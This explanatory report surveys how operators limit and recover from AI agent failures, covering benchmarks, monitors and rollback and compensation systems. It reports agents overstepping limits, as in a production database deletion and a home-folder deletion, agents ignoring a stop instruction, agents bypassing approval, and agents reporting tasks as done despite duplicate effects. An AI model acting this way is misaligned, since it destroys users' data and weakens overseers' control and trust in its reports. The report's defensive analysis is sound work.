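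A stop control would not have helped PocketOS either, since no person could have reacted within nine seconds. It can limit a longer failure, but only if it ends the agent's process or revokes its credentials, because an agent can ignore a message telling it to stop. In a December 2025 case that Crane cites, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

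### From limits to measures

If PocketOS had declared staging as its boundary, the deletion would count as a containment failure from the moment it reached the production volume. Railway's recovery three days later would not change that, because the rental companies had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. These two cases can't show what share of failures are contained, because they became news when the damage spread, and nobody has counted the failures that stayed inside a boundary at other companies.

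The largest possible loss is easier to establish because an operator can work it out before any failure. The operator lists the credentials the agent can reach, finds the most damaging request each one permits, and subtracts whatever people could restore from copies the agent can't reach. For PocketOS, the largest possible loss depends heavily on the limits in place.

| Limit in place | Worst single request | Data lost for good |
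|---|---|---|
| None, and no recent backup outside the volume | Erases the database and its backups | Everything from the last three months |
| Recent off-site backups | Erases the database and the backups stored with it | Little or none, but perhaps days without the data |
| 48-hour delay on every deletion | Schedules the deletion | None, if somebody cancels it in time |
| Token that works only in staging | Erases the test data | Test data only |

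For an agent that makes many small transactions, the bound is a multiplication:

largest loss = highest cost of one action × actions allowed per hour × hours until the agent stops

A support agent that may refund up to $50 at a time, 20 times an hour, could lose $2,000 if stopping it takes two hours. That delay is realistic, since an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*). The $2,000 estimate is useless if the $50 limit is only written in the agent's instructions and the payment system doesn't enforce it.

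Time to stop is the period from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act. It includes the time to notice the problem, so an operator who tests only the stop button will underestimate it. Time to stop hardly mattered for PocketOS because the first harmful action did all the damage.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

If few of an agent's actions are irreversible, an operator can strictly limit those without restricting most of the agent's work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates the proportion from 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API. The company had Claude classify each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions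 or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

The 0.8% is a share of individual calls, so it understates how often an agent does something irreversible during a whole task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, but they are probably concentrated in certain agents, such as those that write to customers. Anthropic could not link the calls into complete runs, and agents that make many calls per task carry more weight in the sample.

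Anthropic also acknowledges that the sample covers only one provider's models, from late 2025 to early 2026, and that Claude could not distinguish real work from tests. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, but they checked Claude's labels against internal data where possible. These checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

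At the time of the PocketOS deletion, a Railway volume deleted in the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but a customer couldn't restore one deleted through the API. Whether an action is reversible depends on the system that receives it, so a model's classification based only on the request and its context may be a guess. The 0.8% is therefore a rough estimate of how rare irreversible actions are. It also doesn't measure harm, since most emails to customers are presumably intentional.

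### Detecting failures while the agent is running

In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and civil society, argues that operators should use automated monitors rather than wait for a person to find the damage. These monitors would follow an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or call a person. The need for them depends on the stakes, whether the actions are reversible, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and remember earlier sessions. The paper classes deleting records as irreversible. Because no single monitor catches everything, it recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

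The PocketOS incident shows why checking an action before it runs matters most for deletions. An alarm one second after the request would have been too late, unless Railway's deletion delay had also applied.

Partnership on AI says that monitoring may cost as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor can miss failures or overwhelm people with alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that having a second language model judge every step costs more than the agent itself. The paper also tests a far cheaper monitor, trained only on healthy runs, which detected 71% of failures in 2,823 agent runs with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

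If 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the 5% applies to the healthy ones, the monitor would raise about 36 correct alarms and 48 false ones, and miss 14 failures. Someone would have to review all 84 alarms. The tests also used fairly small models, so the detection rate may differ for the agents that companies now deploy.

Srikumar, who led the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen also point to the cost of storing detailed logs and paying reviewers who understand the work. They recommend concentrating monitoring on high-stakes agents. As evidence that costs can fall, they cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model output. These once added 23% to computing costs and now add about 1%, because a check that needs little computation covers all traffic and a more intensive one examines only what the first flags. But judging whether a deletion is a mistake may be harder than recognising forbidden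 text. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, also finds that common agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records that monitoring requires.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that tighter constraints on agents don't make monitoring unnecessary, because constraints assume you can predict failures. Crane, for example, had no idea that his token could delete anything. A delay on all deletions would still have worked, without anybody predicting which token an agent would misuse. Limiting the consequences of an agent's actions takes less foresight than limiting its behaviour, and it gives monitors time to work.

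### The cost to autonomy

Operators might object that an agent saves no work if it needs permission for everything. Anthropic argues similarly against rules requiring people to approve every action, which it expects would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its own coding product provides some evidence, since new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but people plausibly do stop reading approval requests when there are hundreds of them.

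This is a good argument against universal approval, but it doesn't apply to most of the limits above. The PocketOS agent could have finished its task in staging without access to production, and a delay before permanent deletion would not have slowed it down. Anthropic's estimate implies that requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce about eight requests per 1,000 tool calls, assuming the software can recognise those actions. Cursor reports that its classifier reviews only a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and isolated environments already cover many of the others.

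The objection is stronger for agents whose main work is irreversible, such as sending messages to customers or paying suppliers. Holding each payment for 48 hours could make a payment agent useless for urgent bills. A cap on each payment and a list of approved recipients would let it pay routine invoices immediately, while a person handled unusual ones. The operator would save less labour, and the agent could still pay the wrong invoice if the amount was under the cap.

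## UndoBench and recovery after a fault in the middle of a task

A cap on each payment limits the cost of one mistake, but it doesn't stop an agent from paying the same invoice twice. This can easily happen when a network fault leaves the agent without a reply to its request. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from October, measures how often agents recover from such faults. The agents completed 83.54% of the runs that had no fault. When a reply went missing partway through, they recovered in only 46.72% of the cases where they had completed the task without the fault.

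### Running each task with and without a fault

UndoBench contains 36 workflows from eight kinds of business software, including payments, databases, messaging and cloud hosting. The main results come from 12 workflows that the researchers set aside while developing the benchmark. An agent attempts each workflow twice, from the same starting state and with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The test software injects a single fault into one of the two attempts. A program then checks the final state of the simulated services, and a log of every change shows whether the agent made any change twice.

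The normal run separates two reasons for failing. An agent that fails 60 of 100 runs with a fault may recover badly, or it may have been unable to do many of those tasks in the first place. Let *C* be 1 if the agent succeeds in the normal run of a pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let *F* be the same for the run with the fault. Then:

conditional recovery success rate = sum of *C* × *F* over all pairs / sum of *C* over all pairs

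In the main study, the agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs. In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, they also succeeded in the paired run with a fault, a rate of 46.72%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39.03%, but it would count 474 pairs as failed recoveries even though the agent failed the task without a fault.

The duplicate effect rate is the share of all pairs in which the run with the fault changed an outside system more times than the task required. It includes the pairs that the conditional rate leaves out, so the two rates don't add up to 100%.

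One successful normal run doesn't prove that an agent can do a task reliably. On a database migration, for example, the agents succeeded in only 60% of normal runs, so some of their failures after a fault may be ordinary inconsistency. But they succeeded in every normal run of eight of the 12 workflows, so inconsistency can explain only a small part of the gap.

### A charge whose confirmation never arrives

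In the paper's main example, an agent renews a subscription. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent, a fault engineers call a lost acknowledgement. The agent sees only a timeout, which is also what it would see if its request had never arrived.

A standard retry loop now sends the request again, although the customer's account is already correct. Nothing in the request marks it as a repeat, so the service charges another 1,200, and the customer has paid 2,400 for one renewal. This time the confirmation arrives, and the agent can report success.

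An idempotency key prevents the second charge if both sides use it properly. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company's server saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it to any later request with that key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if the reply is lost, the retry gets the saved confirmation and the customer pays only once.

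The harness has to send the same key both times. UndoBench's software calculates the key from the task, the tool and the details of the request, so it gets the same key even after a restart. But two intentional payments with identical details within one task would also share a key. If a customer ordered two identical gift cards as separate purchases in that task, the server would process only one.

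The server also has to recognise the key, and many servers don't. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists card payments and subscription billing attempts among the requests that accept keys, which implies that an operator has to check each type of request. In UndoBench, three of the 12 workflows use a server that recognises keys. Three others are safe to repeat for different reasons; Git, for instance, rejects a second release tag with the same name. The other six have no protection against repeated requests.

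### Results by recovery method

Sah and colleagues compared three ways for the harness to handle the missing reply. Naive retry sends the request again up to three times, waiting longer before each attempt. The idempotency method adds a key to every request that changes something. The third method, a restricted version of Sah and colleagues' own recovery system, EvoUndo, keeps a local journal of the agent's calls but can't query the outside service to find out what happened. Each method had 960 pairs, and the agents succeeded in 802 of the normal runs.

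| Method | Conditional recovery | Difference from naive retry, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | – | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | +10.72 (0.00 to 24.23) | 45.42% |
| Local journal | 43.89% | +1.12 (−3.15 to 6.31) | 51.67% |

Keys led to 86 more recoveries than naive retry, all in three workflows. The recovery rate rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. The other ten recoveries came from the database migration, where a rule against duplicate entries also protected the data, so the keys were only part of the reason. In five of the unprotected workflows, both methods produced a duplicate in every run with a fault.

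Sah and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't statistically established an overall advantage for keys. The 95% interval touches zero, and the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons is 1.00. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 12 workflows at random from the 12, with repeats allowed. Nine workflows showed no difference between keys and naive retry, so about 3% of the draws, (9/12)¹², would include only those nine and show no difference. The interval cuts off just the lowest 2.5% of draws, so its lower end is exactly zero. More runs of the same workflows would hardly reduce the uncertainty, which comes from having so few workflows.

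The overall average isn't very useful to an operator because it mainly reflects how many of the 12 servers recognise keys, and an operator's own services will have a different proportion.

### Commercial models

The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, using the same 12 workflows and another 2,880 pairs. These models succeeded in 79.20% of normal runs.

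| Model | Method | Conditional recovery (95% confidence interval) | Duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Naive retry | 21.08% (2.73 to 43.87) | 65.62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Idempotency keys | 33.33% (8.33 to 61.33) | 53.96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Local journal | 22.11% (2.22 to 45.65) | 63.12% |
| GLM-5.2 | Naive retry | 21.89% (0.00 to 50.00) | 51.25% |
| GLM-5.2 | Idempotency keys | 33.07% (3.28 to 65.07) | 41.67% |
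| GLM-5.2 | Local journal | 21.66% (0.00 to 50.25) | 51.88% |

The intervals are very wide, again because there are only 12 workflows. With both models combined, keys raised recovery by 11.73 points (interval 0.07 to 33.25), and the corrected p-value of 0.0528 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Incomplete server support explains most of the weak result for keys in the original test. When the researchers added key support to the servers in all 12 workflows and ran the commercial models again, conditional recovery rose from 33.20% to 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 pairs. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the model's provider returned an error or an invalid response before the agent had called any tool.

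Naive retry is a fixed rule in the harness, and the model doesn't decide whether to resend a request, so the low recovery rates don't show that the commercial models have poor judgement. In a separate test with simulated services, Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, let nine recent models make that decision. The six strongest almost always checked whether the change had gone through and duplicated only 0.5% of the changes whose acknowledgement was lost, though they had been told to perform every action exactly once. When Li added an automatic retry beneath four of the nine models, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. An operator with a capable model may be able to prevent many duplicates by switching off automatic retries for requests that change something.

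### Faults before, during and after the change

A lost acknowledgement happens after the outside system has made the change. Sah and colleagues also injected faults before the change began and when it was partly complete. Only four workflows could simulate a partial change realistically, so the table compares the commercial models' conditional recovery on those four. It also includes a method that checks the outside system before resending a request.

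| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Before the change, the four methods are nearly equal because there is nothing to duplicate. The researchers ran this test on all 12 workflows and found no duplicates in the 3,028 pairs where the agent had succeeded normally.

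Partial changes are the hardest to repair. An idempotency key covers one request, but these workflows need several steps to end in a consistent state. Checking before retrying helped only with a cloud deployment. The harness detected that the new version already existed, and the agent went on to direct traffic to it. For a Git release, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. For a file upload, the check couldn't detect the half-finished upload, so the harness started it again.

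The lost-acknowledgement test may also overstate how well checking first works for faults after a change. In one run, the method recovered in every pair where the agent had succeeded normally, although it couldn't inspect the outcome in seven of the 12 workflows. In those seven it declined to retry, which was always correct because the change had always gone through. If the request had never arrived, the same caution would have left the task undone. Yet the method also recovered from 587 of 759 faults before the change, and at most 320 of those recoveries were in workflows it could inspect. It must have had another way to tell when a retry was safe, probably because the two faults produced different error messages. Some real errors show that a request was never sent, but a timeout leaves open whether it arrived.

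Li avoided this problem by making the responses identical whether or not the change had happened. He also tested a fault that UndoBench leaves out, in which the request is still on its way when the agent checks. The agent sees no change and sends the request again, and both requests go through. The six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when its first request has died. It must then send a second request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead slow and arrives after an hour, the agent sees the same things during those ten minutes, so it still sends the second request. Waiting works if the operator knows the longest possible delay. When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When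 delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct result in only 84%.

The overall duplicate rate in Li's test fell from 28% to 4% when every service supported keys. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent had left the key off its first request or changed it on the retry. The label on an invalid key can also distract some models from the valid one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time. If the harness attached the key, the model would not have to choose one.

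Agents rarely notice the duplicates they create. In 90% of Li's 1,279 runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so relying on such reports would overstate the share of automatic recoveries.

Recovery also depends so strongly on when a fault occurs that an operator can't use any single UndoBench figure as its own recovery share. Across the 12 workflows, the commercial models with naive retry recovered from 78.44% of faults before the change and 21.48% of faults after it. With the same agent and retry rule, the combined share would be about 67% if four in five of an operator's faults came before the change, and about 33% if four in five came after it. Real systems can also have several faults in one run, which UndoBench doesn't test.

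### ReliabilityBench and AgentRewind

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents with repeated runs, reworded instructions and injected faults, over 1,280 runs. It counted recoveries directly, whereas the Princeton study reported fault robustness as a ratio of two accuracies. Agents using ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). Agents using Reflexion, which adds a step of reflecting on failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that simpler retry logic helps, but with so few faults the difference could easily be chance. The study also used older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and ran each task only twice per setting.

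Like the Princeton fault test, ReliabilityBench doesn't cover lost acknowledgements, because its software returns a timeout error without running the tool. The 80.9% can therefore be compared with UndoBench's results for faults before the change, and is close to them.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollback system for agents that work on files. The system saves the agent's conversation and working folder at every step. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, restore both, and bring back a note about what went wrong. In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a command that overwrote six test files. It went back to just before that command, which restored the files without losing the repair.

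On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, rewinding raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restarting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts reached 78.0%, so the ability to return to a chosen point accounts for perhaps ten of the 26 points gained. The researchers also had agents continue from where 50 failed runs had ended. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of these runs, compared with 8% for those that couldn't. In all these tests, a checking program reported which requirement the agent had failed to meet, and an agent working in a company often won't have that feedback.

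AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as an email or a payment. An operator would need compensating actions for those, and rewinding could cause a duplicate if the agent no longer has a record of sending the email. One of the study's tests suggests that a mismatch between the agent's conversation and the state of its environment matters. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but left the files as they were, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rewound.

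## Public reports of recovery in 50 agent systems

UndoBench and AgentRewind tested recovery in purpose-built research environments. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked instead for public reports of people using recovery mechanisms in real work. The study covered 50 agent systems, with evidence up to 9 November 2026, and found 128 such reports. The run recovered fully in 19 and partially in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome of the other ten was unclear.

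### How the study graded the evidence

Twenty-six of the systems are coding harnesses, such as Aider and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Another 12 are open-source platforms for long-running agents, such as OpenHands and n8n. The remaining 12 are research runtimes built to demonstrate a recovery method.

The study looked for eight mechanisms in each system: resuming from a checkpoint, retries and timeouts, rollback, compensation, validation checks, human approval or interruption, sandboxes (isolated environments), and logs detailed enough to help repair a run. It gave each mechanism a level from 0 to 4. Level 0 means the search found nothing. Level 1 is documentation, level 2 a demonstration such as a tutorial, level 3 a measurement in a paper or benchmark, and level 4 a report from an identifiable operator who used the mechanism in a real run. Level 4 includes reports of failure, so an undo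 function that destroyed files in a real run ranks above one that has only passed benchmarks.

Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded all 50 systems without seeing each other's results. They chose the same level in 298 of 400 judgements. Other model-run steps then settled the disagreements and rechecked the most important labels. Hapuarachchi compared every final label and outcome with the cited evidence, but no second person graded the systems independently.

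The outcomes are probably less certain than the levels. In 35 cases, both models classified a mechanism as used in a real run but gave different answers about how well the run had recovered. That number is large compared with 128 reports, so a different reviewer might count a few more or fewer than 19 full recoveries.

### Outcomes by mechanism

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recovery | Partial, failed or unclear |
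|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | 27 | 1 | 26 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| Trace logs | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 | 36 |
| Compensation | 0 | – | – |

Checkpoints are supposed to let an interrupted run continue from a saved state. In 13 of the 27 reports, the run recovered partially, and in 13 it failed. Some users could resume only after deleting stale lock files by hand, and others found the resumed session had lost its settings.

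Human approval led to full recovery in seven cases and failed in nine. Some people managed to interrupt an agent stuck in a loop. In other cases the agent bypassed the approval step, or the person approved something destructive. One user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck package installation, and the agent then ran a deletion command on the user's home folders.

Trace logs are the only mechanism without a failure, but a person still has to use them to work out what happened and fix it. Logs and human approval account for 14 of the 19 full recoveries, so at most five could count as automatic. Even those five may include runs where a person noticed the problem and started the recovery.

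### An undo function that lost the user's work

Aider is a coding agent that uses Git to make its edits reversible. According to Aider's *Git integration*, the agent commits every edit, saving a labelled version of the files. If a file already contains the user's uncommitted changes, Aider commits those first.

In one of Hapuarachchi's cases, an Aider user ran the undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. This can happen even if a tool saves the user's earlier changes. Suppose the agent edits a file, and the user spends the next half hour improving it before deciding that the agent's edit was wrong. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a third-party analysis of Aider's source code, describes an undo that restores the previous committed version. This would remove both the bad edit and the half hour of uncommitted work. According to OpenOxide's analysis, a later version of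 Aider refuses to undo an edit while the affected files have uncommitted changes.

Other products have similar limits. Amazon warns users of its coding tool Kiro that returning to a checkpoint discards any manual edits made since then to the files it restores. Kiro also doesn't track file changes that its agent makes through shell commands, so a rollback can remove the user's work while leaving some of the agent's in place. A Kilo Code user found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents, the helpers it had delegated work to. Cursor's staff confirmed in the forum thread *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents* that their product has the same limitation.

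An operator testing an undo function should therefore include edits by a person, a sub-agent and a shell command, and then check every file. A test with one agent and one edit would miss all of these problems.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

Hapuarachchi warns against reading 19 of 128 reports (15%) as the rate at which recovery works, because 98 of the 128 rest only on GitHub issues. People file issues when something breaks and have no reason to write about a session that resumes normally.

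Public reports can greatly overstate how often recovery fails. Suppose users resume 10,000 sessions and 100 of these attempts fail. If 2% of the people with a failure file an issue, and one in 10,000 of the others mentions a success in public, there will be two reports of failure and about one of success. About two thirds of the public reports would then describe failures, although only 1% of the attempts failed.

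The study records one outcome per mechanism for each system, so the 128 reports aren't a count of incidents either. The 27 checkpoint reports, for example, come from 27 different systems, and a harness whose users filed 300 complaints about its undo function counts the same as one with a single complaint.

The counts are better evidence of how widespread the problems are. In 13 systems, resuming from a checkpoint failed for at least one user, so an operator shouldn't assume that the feature works just because it is documented.

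### A production report without a recovery test

A company could avoid the bias of issue trackers by reporting on all its agents' work, but it would also have to measure recovery. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, uses coding agents. Five automated loops plan changes, write code, review it, release it to a test environment and reconcile the records afterwards. The loops coordinate through shared records on GitHub instead of sending each other messages.

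The researchers, who all work for MewDesign, examined 50 records from 26 work items, created over three days in July 2026. Five proposed code changes reached a "test lock", a record that ties a release to one exact version of the code. Three went on to the test environment, where the system checked that the right version was running, and two stopped before the code was merged. In a later case, a new commit arrived after a change had passed its tests, and the workflow blocked reuse of the old approval and test results.

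This is useful evidence that the checks can stop work, but it doesn't show that the loops can repair a fault. MewDesign's loops do have a recovery procedure. After an interruption, a loop reloads the current state from GitHub and the running service, and checks whether an action has already happened before trying it again. But Pang and colleagues didn't deliberately interrupt a loop or inject a fault, and they state that the correctness of recovery remains untested.

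They also didn't measure how long people worked. In their most detailed case, 8 hours and 59 minutes passed between the plan and the verified test release. The published times show that almost four of those hours were spent waiting for two approvals. About two hours of that wait came after the software didn't accept a reply because it contained extra text along with the approval phrase. The report doesn't include the time people spent reading the plan or checking the code, so another company couldn't use it to estimate how many staff it would need.

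### What an operator would have to log

To calculate a recovery rate, an operator has to record every run, including those that nobody complains about. For each failure, the log needs at least:

- when the failure began and when a person or monitor noticed it
- which recovery mechanism ran, and whether the software or a person started it
- the final state of the affected systems, from a check that doesn't rely on the agent's own report
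- any work that the repair lost or duplicated
- when the result became correct, and how many minutes people spent on it

Pang and colleagues recommend similar measures for future studies, including the rate of duplicate effects, the number and delay of human interventions, and the time until somebody verifies the outcome.

These records let an operator distinguish the repair success rate from the automatic recovery share, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the operator knows of 200 failures, and the software tries to repair 60 of them and succeeds in 45. The repair success rate is 45 of 60, or 75%, which a vendor would probably advertise. The automatic recovery share is 45 of 200, or 22.5%, because it also counts the 140 failures the software never tried to repair.

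The operator also has to check a random sample of the apparently successful runs for failures that nobody noticed. If three out of 300 are wrong, the 9,800 apparently successful runs probably contain about 98 more failures. The automatic recovery share then falls to 45 of 298, or 15%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only three cases.

### Compensation in research systems

No harness or platform in the study offers compensation for an agent's actions in outside systems. That would take software that maps each action to the one that offsets it and runs the right offsetting actions after a failure. An agent with access to a refund tool can still decide to issue a refund itself. Hapuarachchi found something similar to compensation in only two of the 38, Langflow and Letta, and both just clean up their own records when a later step fails.

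The gap may partly reflect the sample, because 26 of the 38 are coding harnesses. Their agents mostly change files, which rollback can restore. A study of agents that book travel or pay suppliers might find more compensation, especially in private systems not covered by public evidence.

Researchers have built compensation into experimental systems. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga, a database technique that divides a long job into small steps and pairs each one with a step that offsets it. In the paper's example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Once the user approves an itinerary, the system books the outbound flight, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the return flight, in that order.

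If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel and then the flight. In general, when step *j* fails, it runs the compensating steps for *j* − 1, *j* − 2 and so on back to 1. It works backwards because later bookings may depend on earlier ones. The system stores confirmation numbers and cancellation policies outside the model because the model might lose them before they are needed. It then revises the affected part of the plan and asks the user to approve it. The user may have to pay cancellation fees even if the trip doesn't go ahead.

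*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to manage most of the recovery, so the agent doesn't have to work out what to undo. RAC records every tool call in a permanent log. If a call fails with an apparently temporary error, RAC retries it. If that doesn't help, RAC uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If no alternative works, RAC goes backwards through the log and undoes each completed action with a compensating tool. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the confirmation number from the original booking. It then gives the agent a summary of what it has undone. Developers can specify which tool undoes which action or let a language model guess.

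In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one. An agent with neither system failed every time, even with written instructions on how to recover. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three setups failed every run. Three runs per system are far too few to rank them. Perera and colleagues were also testing their own system, RAC, and had to modify SagaLLM's code to make it work. Hapuarachchi, who worked on RAC, discloses this conflict of interest in the 50-system study.

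RAC also has some risky defaults. When it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the action as having no side effects, so it would ignore an email the agent had already sent. It always undoes everything, so a failed car rental could cancel a flight and hotel that the traveller would rather keep. The fault UndoBench tests, a charge whose confirmation never arrived, would be especially hard to undo. The published procedure compensates completed actions using their recorded results, but RAC would have recorded this charge as failed, with no confirmation number to use for a refund.

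Compensation can't retract an email, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions until the rest of the job is ready to become final. An agent booking travel makes reservations immediately, because the software can cancel them, but its confirmation email waits in a queue. If a booking fails, the software deletes the queued email. In 500 test runs that should not have sent an email, a system that relied on compensation alone sent 400, and Atomix sent none. In separate runs that should each have sent one email, Atomix delivered all 500.

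Atomix depends on developers labelling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out.

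## GuardedAct and the damage done by automatic repairs

Some agents repair failures they did not cause, such as a web service running out of memory. Each repair changes a live system, so it can break services that were still working. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both recovery and damage. When a language model's repairs ran immediately, the system recovered in 64.0% of trials, but the repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that the original fault had not affected. With the team's safeguards, called GuardedAct, the recovery rate rose to 87.4% and the share of unaffected services degraded by repairs fell to 5.2%.

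### How GuardedAct handles a repair

The test application imitates a social network and runs as 30 pods, which are small units of software that depend on one another. GuardedAct receives a diagnosis of the fault, a map of these dependencies, and recent data on load, response times and errors. It then works in five steps:

1. The model proposes a ranked list of repairs from five permitted types: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting its request rate, or restoring an earlier configuration.
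2. A sandbox tries out each proposal on simple stand-ins for the real services. It replays the last five minutes of data and simulates the next 60 seconds.
3. The software estimates how much the repair would disrupt other services, a quantity called the blast radius.
4. A gate runs the repair automatically if it seems safe and easy to reverse. Otherwise a person reviews it.
5. A health check follows the repair, and the software tries to roll the repair back if the check fails.

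The blast radius covers every service within three dependency steps of the target:

blast radius = sum of (service's traffic weight × fraction of the simulated time it is degraded)

Traffic weights run from 0 to 1. A service is degraded if its 99th-percentile latency (the response time that 99% of requests stay within) rises by more than 50% or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. If a repair degrades a service with weight 0.8 for half the time and one with weight 0.2 throughout, the repair's blast radius is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

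The gate combines this estimate with a reversibility score, *r*, for each type of action:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius among the candidates) × (1 − *r*)

Cai and colleagues set *r* at 0.90 for restoring a configuration, 0.45 for rate limiting, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. A repair runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6. A restart with half the largest blast radius has a confidence of 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.10), or 0.55, so it goes to a person.

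This formula compares each candidate only with the others for the same incident, so a dangerous repair can pass if another proposal is much worse. Restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.9, so it passes however many services it would disrupt. An operator could add a fixed upper limit on the blast radius.

### Results for the four methods

The researchers injected five faults: an overloaded processor, a five-second delay in one service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit and random network delays. They ran 100 trials of each fault, 500 in total. A trial counted as a recovery if the system returned to a healthy state within five minutes. A service was healthy if, for three consecutive ten-second checks, its 99th-percentile latency was within 20% of its pre-incident level and its error rate was below 1%.

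| Measure | Model alone | Fixed rules | Restricted actions, no sandbox | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage (unaffected services that the repair degraded) | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Mean time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks after a failed health check | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

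The three methods that use a language model all used the same one, which the paper describes only as a proprietary "GPT-4-level" model. It is probably much weaker than the best models of 2026.

Limiting the model to five types of action, on its own, raised recovery by 14 points and reduced damage by 11.4 points, more than half of the total improvements of 23.4 and 20.4 points. It also requires the fewest resources of the safeguards, since it needs no sandbox or reviewer.

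### Why recovery needs a damage measure

The unguarded model failed to recover the system in 36% of trials. If all its collateral damage had happened in those trials, it would have degraded an average of 71% of the unaffected services in each one (25.6/36). More likely, it also damaged other services in many of the trials that counted as recoveries. An operator who checked only the service with the original fault would record these as successful repairs and overstate the automatic recovery share.

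The worst damage came from the memory leak, where the unguarded model's restarts disrupted three other services and the damage rate reached 35%. Three services would be about a tenth of an application with 30 pods, so the 35% may be a share of a smaller group of services. Anyone who adopts this measure should state which services it covers.

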